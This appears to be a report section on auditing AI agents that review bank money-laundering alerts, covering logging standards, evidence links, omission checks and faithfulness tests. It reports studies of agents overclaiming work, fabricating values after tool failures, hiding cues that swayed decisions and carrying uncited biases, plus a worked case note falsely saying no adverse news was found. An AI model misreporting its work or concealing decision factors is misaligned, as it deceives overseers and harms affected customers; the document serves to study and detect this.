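A bank can use OpenTelemetry instead of inventing its own log format. In OpenTelemetry, the record of one job is a trace, and each step in it, with a start and an end, is a span. There are span types for calling a model, running a tool and invoking another agent, and "timeout" is one of the example values for the error field. But recording the system instructions and the messages sent to the model is optional, and a bank that doesn't switch this on could have a list of steps without the content it needs to explain why an alert was closed.

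The AI conventions have also been changing quickly. OpenTelemetry still labelled them "Development" in spring 2026, and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a search for the old name would miss newer logs. The bank should store the convention's version with each log. It also has to choose between OpenTelemetry's conventions and a separate set called OpenInference. Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) warns that a poor choice can leave out the details needed when an agent misbehaves.

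The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several relevant drafts. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a hash-chained log format with compulsory fields for the agent's identity, its actions and their outcomes. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format for recording an agent's exchanges, and *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026) covers tracing work through a chain of agents. These drafts may change or lapse, so a supplier that follows one can't claim to meet an IETF standard. Another draft, on managing agents' identities, sets out seven minimum audit fields. Zhao notes that they include the requested action but not its details. A log with only those fields could show that the agent searched the news but not whose name it searched for.

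Formal standards are further along. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at its final-draft stage in September 2026, and a European one, EN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The European standard is meant to support the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the start of this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest, from the August 2026 date that Sharif gives. It would apply to an agent that reviews alerts only if the law classifies that use as high-risk.

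### How much of the system goes to checking

In October 2026, McKinsey estimated that 30 to 50 percent of an agent network may need to be dedicated to quality assurance and traceability, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey, a consulting firm, has a commercial interest in such projects and had already promoted agents for this work in *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*. A large allowance for checking makes a project bigger, which suits a consultant, but it also makes agents harder to sell as a way to save money, so McKinsey had some reason not to exaggerate the estimate.

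The estimate is hard to use in a budget because The Tribune doesn't explain whether the percentage is a share of the agents, the computing power or the cost. If it is a share of the agents, a network of ten would have three to five that check or document the work of the others.

Most of that effort would probably go to quality assurance, since writing the log takes milliseconds and storing the transactions takes a few gigabytes a year. But adding more checking agents doesn't necessarily improve the checking. An agent that reads only the draft note on the garden centre can't tell that the news search failed, while a few lines of ordinary code that read the status field would detect the failure every time.

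## Linking each statement in the case note to its evidence

The status field shows whether a search ran, but not whether the agent described the results correctly. To check that, someone has to compare the statements in the case note with the records behind them. An evidence link makes this quicker by pointing from a statement to the exact record. FIS says its agent links every statement this way. A link can lead to a real record that doesn't support the statement, so a bank that buys or builds such a feature should ask what the software checks before it shows a link.

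### Splitting the note into claims

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the note into claims that someone can check one at a time.
2. Attach each claim to a record in the event log, and to the field in that record on which it relies.
3. Recalculate every figure in code from the stored records.
4. Check that the record supports the claim.
5. Mark any conclusion that goes beyond the records as an inference, and list the claims it rests on.

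Splitting a sentence into claims takes judgment because a claim may depend on words elsewhere in the sentence. In the Larkfield Gardens note, "in deposits of similar size" means little without "the same weeks last year" from earlier in the sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would turn a true claim false or a false one true. The comparison with last year meets that test, so it belongs in the claim. Even careful splitting can distort a text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a claim stays true when it is split. The bank should therefore keep the original sentence beside the claims taken from it.

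The third step should be done in code because language models misstate numbers. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, uses a language model to explain why its detection system flagged an account as a possible money mule. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three models tested sometimes exaggerated how much a factor had added to the risk score, occasionally by ten times. A formal checking system described in *SoK* compared financial claims with filed data and accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

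### The garden centre's note, claim by claim

The agent's draft note read: "Cash up 6 percent on the same weeks last year, in deposits of similar size. No adverse news found." Suppose it also gave a reason for closing the alert, "Consistent with seasonal trade", and that last year's cash came in nine deposits between $7,900 and $9,400. The entry numbers below refer to the log of 19 May.

| Claim | Evidence link | Check | Result |
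|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits from 1 to 18 May 2026 came to $81,400 | Entry 4, nine amounts | Code adds them up | Supported |
| Cash deposits in the same weeks of 2025 came to $76,900 | Entry 4, nine amounts | Code adds them up | Supported |
| Cash rose by 6 percent | The two totals above | 81,400 ÷ 76,900 = 1.0585 | Supported, after rounding |
| Deposits were of similar size in both years | Entry 4, all 18 amounts | Averages of $9,044 and $8,544; none above $10,000 | Supported, if the bank defines "similar" |
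| A news search found nothing adverse | Entry 7, status and result | The status is "timeout" | Not supported |
| The deposits are consistent with seasonal trade | The claims above; entry 3, type of business | An analyst's judgement | Inference |

The note contains only one figure, but that figure depends on two totals and on a choice of dates. The comparison is fair because the period from 1 to 18 May has twelve business days in both years, but the number may differ in other years. The bank should set the rule for choosing dates in code, or an agent could end up using whichever period makes the increase look smallest. "Similar" needs a rule too, for example that the averages differ by less than 10 percent and that neither year has a deposit above $10,000.

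"Seasonal trade" is an inference, since no record contains it. Marking it as one lets an analyst accept every figure in the note and still disagree with the conclusion.

### Citation validity and evidence support

Citation validity is the share of citations that point to an existing record. Evidence support is the share of claims that the cited record backs up. All five factual claims in the note cite existing records, so its citation validity is 100 percent. Four of the five are supported, so its evidence support is 80 percent. The unsupported claim is "No adverse news found", which cites entry 7, a search for the right business that never finished.

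Software can enforce citation validity by rejecting any identifier that isn't in the log. This is an advantage over citing the open web, where *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses are invented. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, unless the claim is a figure, and support can be partial. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) grades each pair of claim and source as full, partial or no support. If the claim about similar deposits linked to only three of last year's nine, it should be graded "partial", and an analyst would know to look at the other six.

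### A trial on money-laundering alerts

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, measured both properties on money-laundering alerts. Their system first collects a small set of evidence for each alert: policy text, customer details, the reason for the alert, transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier. A language model then chooses whether to dismiss the alert, monitor the customer or escalate.

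The model must answer in a fixed format that includes its decision, its confidence, a written rationale with citations, and recommended next steps. It must also list the evidence that supports the decision separately from the evidence that contradicts it or is missing. A program then checks the answer for invented identifiers, unsupported claims, and amounts or dates that conflict with the records, and has the model correct any it finds. Finally, the system runs counterfactual tests, changing or removing facts to see whether the decision and rationale change as they should.

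Torres and colleagues compared the full system with five alternatives:

| Method | Escalation F1 | Citation validity | Evidence support | Counterfactual faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
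| Full system | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

F1 combines precision and recall. Of the alerts the full system escalated, 53 percent were suspicious according to the data (precision). It escalated 75 percent of all suspicious alerts (recall), so it missed one in four. The fixed rules missed slightly fewer, 22 percent, but only 18 percent of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. A bank that is mainly worried about wrong closures should look at recall before F1.

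Most of the improvement in the links came from giving the model evidence to cite. The counterfactual checks improved the links less but helped more with faithfulness. The faithfulness score of 0.76 means that when the researchers removed an important item and reran the model, it stopped citing the item and adjusted its answer as expected about three times in four. Errors in figures fell from 11 percent with the model alone to 6 percent with retrieved evidence and 3 percent with the full system. Citation validity reached only 0.98, which is odd because a program was supposed to reject every invented identifier. Perhaps the system stopped retrying after a few failed corrections.

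The 0.88 for evidence support comes from a lenient test. Torres and colleagues count a sentence as supported if the cited evidence contains its names and figures. "The customer withdrew $8,900 and $9,300" would probably pass, although the garden centre deposited those sums. About one sentence in eight still failed. If failures were independent, a six-sentence note would have a 54 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. Such sentences probably cluster in the worst notes, so the true share of affected notes may be lower.

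### What the trial says about a real bank

The main data set was SynthAML, which Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) built from real alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord and described in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*. (Torres and colleagues call it "SynthAML10", apparently because a reference number follows the name in the original article.) It contains 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions. For each transaction it gives the time, the direction, the type (card, cash, international or wire) and the size on a standardised scale. It doesn't include branches, counterparties, customer profiles or amounts in kroner. All the customers are private individuals, so the garden centre's alert could not appear in it.

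Torres and colleagues added AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among invented transactions, and wrote the policy documents themselves. They also mention summaries of past SynthAML cases that list top counterparties. SynthAML has no counterparty data, so the counterparties must have come from somewhere else, but the paper doesn't explain where.

SynthAML's labels, "report" and "dismiss", are a further limit because they reflect what a bank did with its alerts, not whether anyone laundered money. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* gives the same warning about data from the Norwegian bank DNB. An agent tested on CommunityBank's old dispositions could score well by closing alerts that nobody had investigated. In SynthAML, a statistical model generated the outcomes along with the transactions, so there are no investigators'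 reasons to compare with the agent's.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Jensen and colleagues tested how well ordinary models could tell reported alerts from dismissed ones, on a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. On the synthetic data, their best model reached 64 percent, and boosted trees did about as well. Torres and colleagues report a precision of 42 percent and a recall of 66 percent for their own boosted trees. If about 17 percent of alerts were reported, as in SynthAML, those figures would normally mean at least 74 percent on the same scale. AMLSim's planted patterns may be easier to find, which could explain the difference, but Torres and colleagues don't separate the results by data set or name the language models.

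A bank can reasonably conclude that making a model cite supplied records, and checking the citations with a program, is better than letting the model write freely. The bank can't use 0.88 or 0.62 as an estimate for its own agent. To get an estimate, it would need a trial on its own past alerts, which Torres and colleagues also recommend before live use.

### How the links in research reports compare

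Studies of agents that write research reports from the web have found a similar but wider gap between working links and supported claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Newer versions of these models may do better.

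Support also fell as the agents searched more. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it dropped from 79 percent at a limit of two tool calls to 46 percent at ten and 17 percent at 150. Support declined more slowly with Claude Opus 4.6, from 80 to 58 percent. The garden centre's investigation used six calls, so more searching isn't automatically safer even in a small case. But the decline may well be smaller with bank data, because a deposit record has a few fixed fields, while a web page is long and loosely written.

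The low support may be partly due to how Onweller and colleagues assigned citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, their program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to cover. Giving each claim its own link avoids this problem.

When several agents share the work, links can also go missing between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences from three research systems with the material each agent had received. It separated invented statements from three citation faults: relying on uncited material, giving no citation, and giving too few. In Nvidia's AI-Q, extracts from single documents had faults in 4 percent of cases, while summaries of several documents had faults in 62 percent of sentences. Citations became more reliable when the researchers gave the writing agent original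 extracts instead of another agent's notes and told it to avoid uncited information. A bank's transaction agent should likewise pass on the deposit records, not just a summary such as "cash in line with last year".

Hirsch and colleagues used a language model to do the checking, and its labels matched people's labels for 76 percent of 50 sentences. A bank that automates the fourth step of the procedure should also measure how often its checker agrees with people.

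### Why links can't reveal omissions

If the analyst reruns the news search on the garden centre and finds nothing, all five factual claims will have support. The note will then score 100 percent on both measures, even though it omits the two same-day deposits at different branches.

Checking the links will never uncover this, because every check starts from a sentence in the note. Looking for records that no claim cites wouldn't help either, because the $81,400 total links to all nine deposits, including these two. The note leaves out what is unusual about them, and an analyst would notice only by opening the list and comparing dates and branches. *SoK* makes the general point that a sound claim can mislead when readers infer more than the evidence supports. Readers of this note would infer that nothing else about the deposits needed explaining.

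OCBC's system requires the model to name the data behind each warning sign, but an accurate case note can still be incomplete. On 20 confirmed mule alerts, reviewers scored the bank's chosen model 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness. A rival model scored 3.65 for accuracy and 3.30 for completeness. The chosen model also listed fewer warning signs per case. A model can improve its accuracy by writing less, so a bank that checks only the links between statements and evidence may reward a model for leaving things out.

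Asking a second model to check for omissions works poorly. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts deleted, and asked for the missing parts. Models that were almost perfect at finding text inserted into poems were far worse at finding deleted text. The researchers think this is because a deletion leaves nothing for the model to attend to.

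Those were early 2025 models, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in checks on medical notes. They paired correct notes with copies that contained one error. Across eight ways of asking, the checker rated the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement. For omissions the figure was 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. People can't be relied on to catch omissions either. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions in draft messages to patients.

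### Searching for what the note leaves out

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the checker first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. A more cautious version caught 25 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, and the company behind the study runs such checkers commercially, so it had no reason to understate the results. Checking notes against bank records should be easier because code can extract many of the facts without a language model.

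For cash alerts, the bank can write a list of required checks that software runs on the transactions before the agent drafts its note. The list might include days with more than one deposit, use of more than one branch, daily cash above $10,000, and any deposit above $10,000 in the same weeks last year. For the garden centre, the software would report two deposits at two branches on one day, totalling $18,200. It would then prevent the alert from being closed until the note contained a statement linked to that finding. This would mark where the note had left something out. In *AbsenceBench*, marking the places where text was missing improved the models' scores by 36 percent on average. However, required checks find only what someone thought to put on the list.

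A mandatory section for contrary evidence is a broader safeguard. The case note could adapt the format that Torres and colleagues use, with one heading for "Evidence against closing" and another for evidence the agent couldn't get, such as the timed-out news search. If the agent finds no evidence against closing, it should have to state what it looked for. But it could still list only trivia, such as an out-of-date phone number, and leave out the branches. The results in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* don't measure whether the list of contradicting evidence was complete.

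A second search can look for facts that the first agent missed. The bank starts a separate run with the alert and the records but without the first agent's note, and instructs it to find reasons to escalate. This run needs permission to make new tool calls because it might look up something the first agent never checked, such as which branches the garden centre used last year. Software or an analyst then checks whether the note includes each fact the second run found. Using a different model for the second run may be worthwhile, since two runs of the same model could overlook the same facts.

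An agent told to argue for escalation will nearly always find arguments for it. If most of them are trivial, analysts will stop reading, so the bank has to limit the agent's output to facts that could change the disposition. The bank can test all three measures together by deleting one important fact from each of 100 sound notes and counting how many deletions the measures catch.

If the second search finds that the garden centre used only one branch last year, the note might read: "Cash up 6 percent on the same weeks last year, in deposits of similar size. No adverse news. Evidence against closing: two deposits on one day at different branches, $18,200 in total; customer used one branch last year. Inference: seasonal trade explains the amount of cash but not the second branch." An analyst who read this would probably send the alert to Level 2, even though every statement about the deposits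 in the shorter note was true.

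## Testing whether the agent's stated reasoning is how it decided

A case note can be accurate, complete and properly linked and still not explain why the agent closed the alert. The garden centre's note compares this year's cash with last year's. Suppose the model would have proposed closure whatever last year's figures were, because the file showed that an analyst had closed a similar alert before. The note would not show this.

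An examiner who asks why the agent closed an alert is asking three questions: whether the agent did what it reports, whether the facts support the conclusion, and whether the stated factors caused the decision. The examiner can answer the first from the event log, and evidence links help with the second. Researchers call the third faithfulness, and only experiments can provide evidence about it.

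If the records support closing an alert, how the agent reached that decision matters little for that alert, since the legal test is whether the bank had reason to suspect something. It matters more for the other alerts the agent closes. If the agent relies on earlier closures rather than on the deposits, it will also close the alert on a customer whose deposits have changed, and write a similar note. If it treats customers differently because of their nationality, the bank has a discrimination problem that no single note will show.

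### Agents that misreport their own work

Agents often claim to have done more than they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models for this, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers gave the models folders of documents or code to review, each small enough to take in at once, and asked them to report how they had covered the material. They counted a file as read if a tool call returned even one line found only in that file.

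In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4 percent ended in a misleading report; about 53 percent claimed a full review, and about 27 percent didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

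Requiring the agent to share the work with other agents improved coverage, but when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose that it was incomplete. A bank that divides an investigation among several agents should therefore use the log to check coverage.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates they found are probably too high for an alert that needs six tool calls. A Level 2 investigation with several years of statements is closer to what they tested.

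An agent may also report a value that no tool returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, by asking it to look up facts such as an account balance with a tool that never returned a usable answer. With a typical business prompt, 14.1 percent of the replies either presented a value anyway or gave a false excuse for not having one. The rate was 45 percent when the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, and zero when the tool reported an error.

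The garden centre's news search timed out and returned an error, which is the kind of failure that this model reported correctly. Masked fields look more dangerous for a bank, which may hide a customer's earlier SARs from some of its systems. An agent that looks them up could receive a masked field marked "success" and write that the customer had no earlier SARs.

Sethi and colleagues also reduced the rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered. A bank can do the same, though it should still have software compare the model's statement with the log.

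Agents can also build on their own false reports. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation message that never appeared, and then created calendar entries from reservation details it never saw. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false claims of success are much rarer where an independent process can verify the agent's actions. In one set of tasks, the rate was 3 percent where this was possible and 44 to 52 percent elsewhere.

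A bank can catch all of these errors by comparing the agent's account with the log. Checking what caused the agent's decision is harder, because the log doesn't record causes.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

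In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on twelve models whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice exam questions and six kinds of cue from Chen and colleagues (2025). The models switched to the answer the cue suggested 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent, and larger models were not noticeably better.

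The kind of cue and the grading method both mattered a great deal. In one method, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the cue. The other method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the sixth cue, which only changed the order of the answers. The bank equivalents are not from Young.

| Cue | Possible equivalent at a bank | Acknowledged, Claude grader | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
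|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | An earlier closure on the same customer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | A private banker's view of the client | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | A "suggested disposition" field in the alert | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic marker expects | A prompt that describes how quality assurance scores files | 77.7% | 80.6% |
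| An answer obtained without permission | Data the agent should not have been able to open | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge the cue about their own earlier answer, which most closely resembles the risk that wrongly closing one alert leads an agent to wrongly close another. The two grading methods gave acknowledgment rates for this cue that differ by a factor of almost two, so a bank shouldn't quote either rate as a fact about its own agent. Even at the higher rate, the models didn't mention the cue in nearly a third of the answers it changed.

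The disagreement probably arises because a keyword search counts any mention, even one in passing. A bank's own checks would have the same problem. An agent that lists "one earlier alert, closed" as background in a case note has mentioned the closure without disclosing that its decision rested on it.

Acknowledgments of cues also appear far more often in a model's reasoning text than in its final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A case note corresponds to the final answer, so a bank that stores only the note would lose most of these acknowledgments.

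Exam questions with planted cues are artificial, and small changes in wording can move the results a long way. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, Young's rate was 74.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent. Young thinks that more explicit cues are part of the reason. The problem is not confined to planted cues, though. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, although less of it in models trained to reason at length. ("Chain of thought" is the field's term for reasoning that a model writes out step by step.)

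### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind on an early Anthropic model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If it gave the same answer as with the full text, the sentences they had cut had made no difference.

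The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. The model could answer the science questions without working anything out, so its reasoning there was mostly post-hoc, meaning it was written after the conclusion was certain.

The corruption test inserts a mistake into the model's written reasoning and lets the model continue from there. One problem involved taking 24 percent of 30 percent. Changing the 24 to 20 led the model to work out 6 percent instead of 7.2 and choose a different answer, so it was evidently using the calculation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a model can depend on the steps it writes down and also on something it leaves out.

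If a bank's prompt makes the agent write an analysis before proposing a disposition, a tester could change a statement in that analysis and see whether the proposal changes. For the garden centre, the tester would replace "last year's deposits were of similar size" with "last year's deposits were all above $10,000" and let the model finish. If it still proposed closure, the comparison might not have affected its decision. But the model also has the real transactions, so it might have corrected for the false statement. The tester would have to read the rest of the analysis to tell which.

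Alert review probably contains both kinds of task. Tracing money through five accounts resembles the algebra problems, since a model is unlikely to manage it without intermediate steps. But a model could decide without such steps whether a 6 percent rise in a garden centre's cash in May is suspicious, so its stated reasoning there is more likely to be post-hoc.

### Some providers return only a summary

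Banks that rent a model often can't run the truncation test on its actual reasoning, because they never receive it in a form they can cut or corrupt. Anthropic states in its documentation that the thinking text it returns is always a summary of Claude's reasoning, and that many models omit it by default. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's interface returns the reasoning in encrypted form with an optional summary.

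A summary is also a further step away from the decision, and it may leave out something the reasoning mentioned, such as an earlier closure. The event log should therefore label this field "summary of reasoning", and the bank should check that the default setting hasn't left it empty. FIS, whose agent uses Claude, says its system logs the reasoning. Unless FIS has a special arrangement with Anthropic, the logged text must be either a summary or an explanation the model wrote as part of its output.

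Newer models may not make this easier, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Changing the facts of the case

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one fact in the input, runs the model again and compares the decisions. This doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. Under the working definition in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it mentions the change when the change altered the decision and omits it otherwise. An explanation can therefore fail by leaving out a factor that mattered or by citing one that made no difference.

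A single edit to the input can show what influenced a model's answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3, a Google model, misdescribed the output of a short piece of code with two parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, so the names had misled the model.

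They also tested whether a second model could read the transcript and predict whether a given change would matter, without running the edit. Giving it three tools that interpret a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. A bank should be sceptical of a supplier who offers to read the agent's true reasons from that activity, at least until the supplier can predict the outcome of tests like these.

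The published work closest to a bank's decisions is probably *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven 2025 models on pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect, and checked whether that difference affected approval without the models citing it in their reasoning. With 2,500 applications, it found uncited effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points on approval rates from attributes such as gender, ethnicity, English proficiency and formal writing.

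Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When the decision changed with the applicant's religion, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the one it refused and as acceptable in the one it approved. A reviewer who saw only one of the files would have been satisfied with the explanation in it.

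Arcuschin and colleagues tried their method on models they had instructed to be secretly biased, and it detected 85 percent of the biases. So a test that detects no bias is reassuring but not conclusive, and it covers only the factors that someone thought to include.

### A test for the garden-centre agent

Torres and colleagues ran counterfactual tests on money-laundering alerts, which is where their faithfulness score of 0.76 came from, but a bank needs results for its own agent. For the garden centre, three changes would be useful:

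- Change the owner's nationality in the customer profile. The disposition should stay the same.
- Remove last year's transactions. The agent should escalate more often, and its notes should stop comparing the two years.
- Add an alert from May 2025 that an analyst closed as "seasonal trade". The file has no earlier alerts, so this is a clean change. The bank has to decide beforehand how much weight an earlier closure deserves.

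The tester first builds a copy of the agent's tools that answers from stored data. The copy has to handle any reasonable query, because the agent may search differently each time. Each change to the data must appear everywhere it would in reality. If the profile says the owner is Portuguese but an identity document says American, the agent may escalate because of the contradiction.

Changing the customer's name needs even more care, since a different name can produce different news results. If the agent then escalates because of an article about someone else, the name affected the decision through the evidence. To find out whether the name has its own effect, the tester has to give the agent the same articles for both names. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) similarly separates legitimate signals from direct use of a protected attribute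 in statistical models. Nationality raises a similar difficulty if the bank's policy treats links to certain countries as a risk, so the test should use a nationality that the policy doesn't mention.

The tester writes down the expected results, then runs each version of the file many times, because the agent may reach different dispositions on identical files. The tester should do the full set of runs on the unchanged file twice, to show how much the counts vary when nothing has changed. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test then reads the agent's notes and records which factors it gave as reasons.

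The counts below are invented and assume 200 runs of each version. The 95 percent interval is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the counts.

| Version of the file | Closed | Escalated | Change in closure rate | 95% interval | Closure notes that mention the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Original, second batch | 163 | 37 | +1.5 points | −6 to +9 | – |
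| Owner's nationality changed | 150 | 50 | −5 points | −13 to +3 | 0 |
| Last year's transactions removed | 70 | 130 | −45 points | −54 to −36 | 63 |
| Earlier closure added | 184 | 16 | +12 points | +5 to +19 | 6 |

Removing last year's transactions had a large effect, which supports the agent's stated reason. The comparison with last year usually affects the outcome, but it isn't always decisive, because the agent still closed the alert in 70 runs without it. In 63 of those runs, the agent wrote in its note that the figures were missing. The tester should read the other seven notes closely, because if any of them still compares the two years, the agent invented the comparison.

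The agent chose closure 24 more times when the file included the earlier closure, but only six notes gave the earlier closure as a reason. At least 18 of the extra closures therefore depended on something the notes didn't disclose. Even at the low end of the interval, about 11 extra closures, some would be unexplained. This is the failure one would expect from the hint tests. The bank could hide earlier dispositions from the agent until the agent has proposed its own.

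The nationality result is unclear. The 5-point fall could be due to chance, but the true fall could also be as large as 13 points. The bank needs more runs before it can report "no effect found" or conclude that the agent is biased.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for each version:

runs ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average closure rate of the two versions and d is the difference between them. This many runs gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the usual 5 percent threshold. For a fall from 80 to 75 percent, p is 0.775 and d is 0.05, so each version needs about 1,100 runs. Detecting the 12-point rise takes about 135 runs per version, and detecting the 45-point fall takes about 20. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. With 30 runs per version, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, a test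 starting from an 80 percent closure rate would reliably detect only a difference of about 35 points.

One agent would need a little over ten hours to run each of two versions 1,100 times, at Starling's reported 17 seconds per alert. That is practical for an important question but not for every closed alert.

Repeated runs of one file also measure the agent's behavior only on that file. To test whether nationality affects the agent's decisions in general, the bank should run both versions of many alerts once each and count the pairs in which the disposition changed. Suppose it tests 2,000 alerts and 200 change, 120 from closure to escalation and 80 the other way. If nationality had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. This comparison is McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used for the loan applications.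 The net effect in this example is 40 more escalations in 2,000 alerts, or 2 percentage points.

A bank that tests twenty factors should expect about one false alarm at the 5 percent threshold, even if none of the factors matters. It can set a stricter threshold or repeat any positive result on fresh alerts. The results apply only to the version of the agent that the bank tested.

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

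Stated reasoning can still be useful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that critics hold it to too high a standard. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for long or complicated tasks, rather than as a narrative of its thoughts. On this view, an agent's reasoning should be more informative in harder investigations.

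The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also argues that researchers have read too much into the early experiments. By contrast, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating chain of thought as an explanation of the model at all. It estimates that about a quarter of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers it sampled treated it that way.

Reading the agent's stated reasoning is a good way for a bank to find bad closures. If the reasoning includes "an analyst closed this last year, so close it again", the bank has found a likely problem and should investigate. But reading it is a poor way to certify that a closure was sound, because the hint tests show that models often leave out what influenced them, so an explanation containing only good reasons may be incomplete.

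Defenders of AI agents also point out that people rationalise. A human analyst may decide within seconds that a garden centre is harmless, perhaps because she shops there, and then look for figures to put in the note. CommunityBank's analysts used a ready-made reason and didn't look for figures. Banks have never had to prove that an analyst's written reason was her actual reason, so it may seem unfair to demand this of software.

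If the records in a single file support closing the alert, an examiner has little reason to demand more from an agent than from a human analyst. But an examiner can ask an analyst what she looked at and why the second branch didn't trouble her, and her manager can discipline her if her answers are poor. An agent's hidden habit also affects far more alerts than one analyst's.

A bank can show an agent the same file 200 times overnight with one fact changed, which wouldn't work with an analyst because she would remember the file. It would be odd for a bank to defend its agent by pointing to the weaknesses of human explanations without running the one test that works better on software.

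### What the bank can tell an examiner

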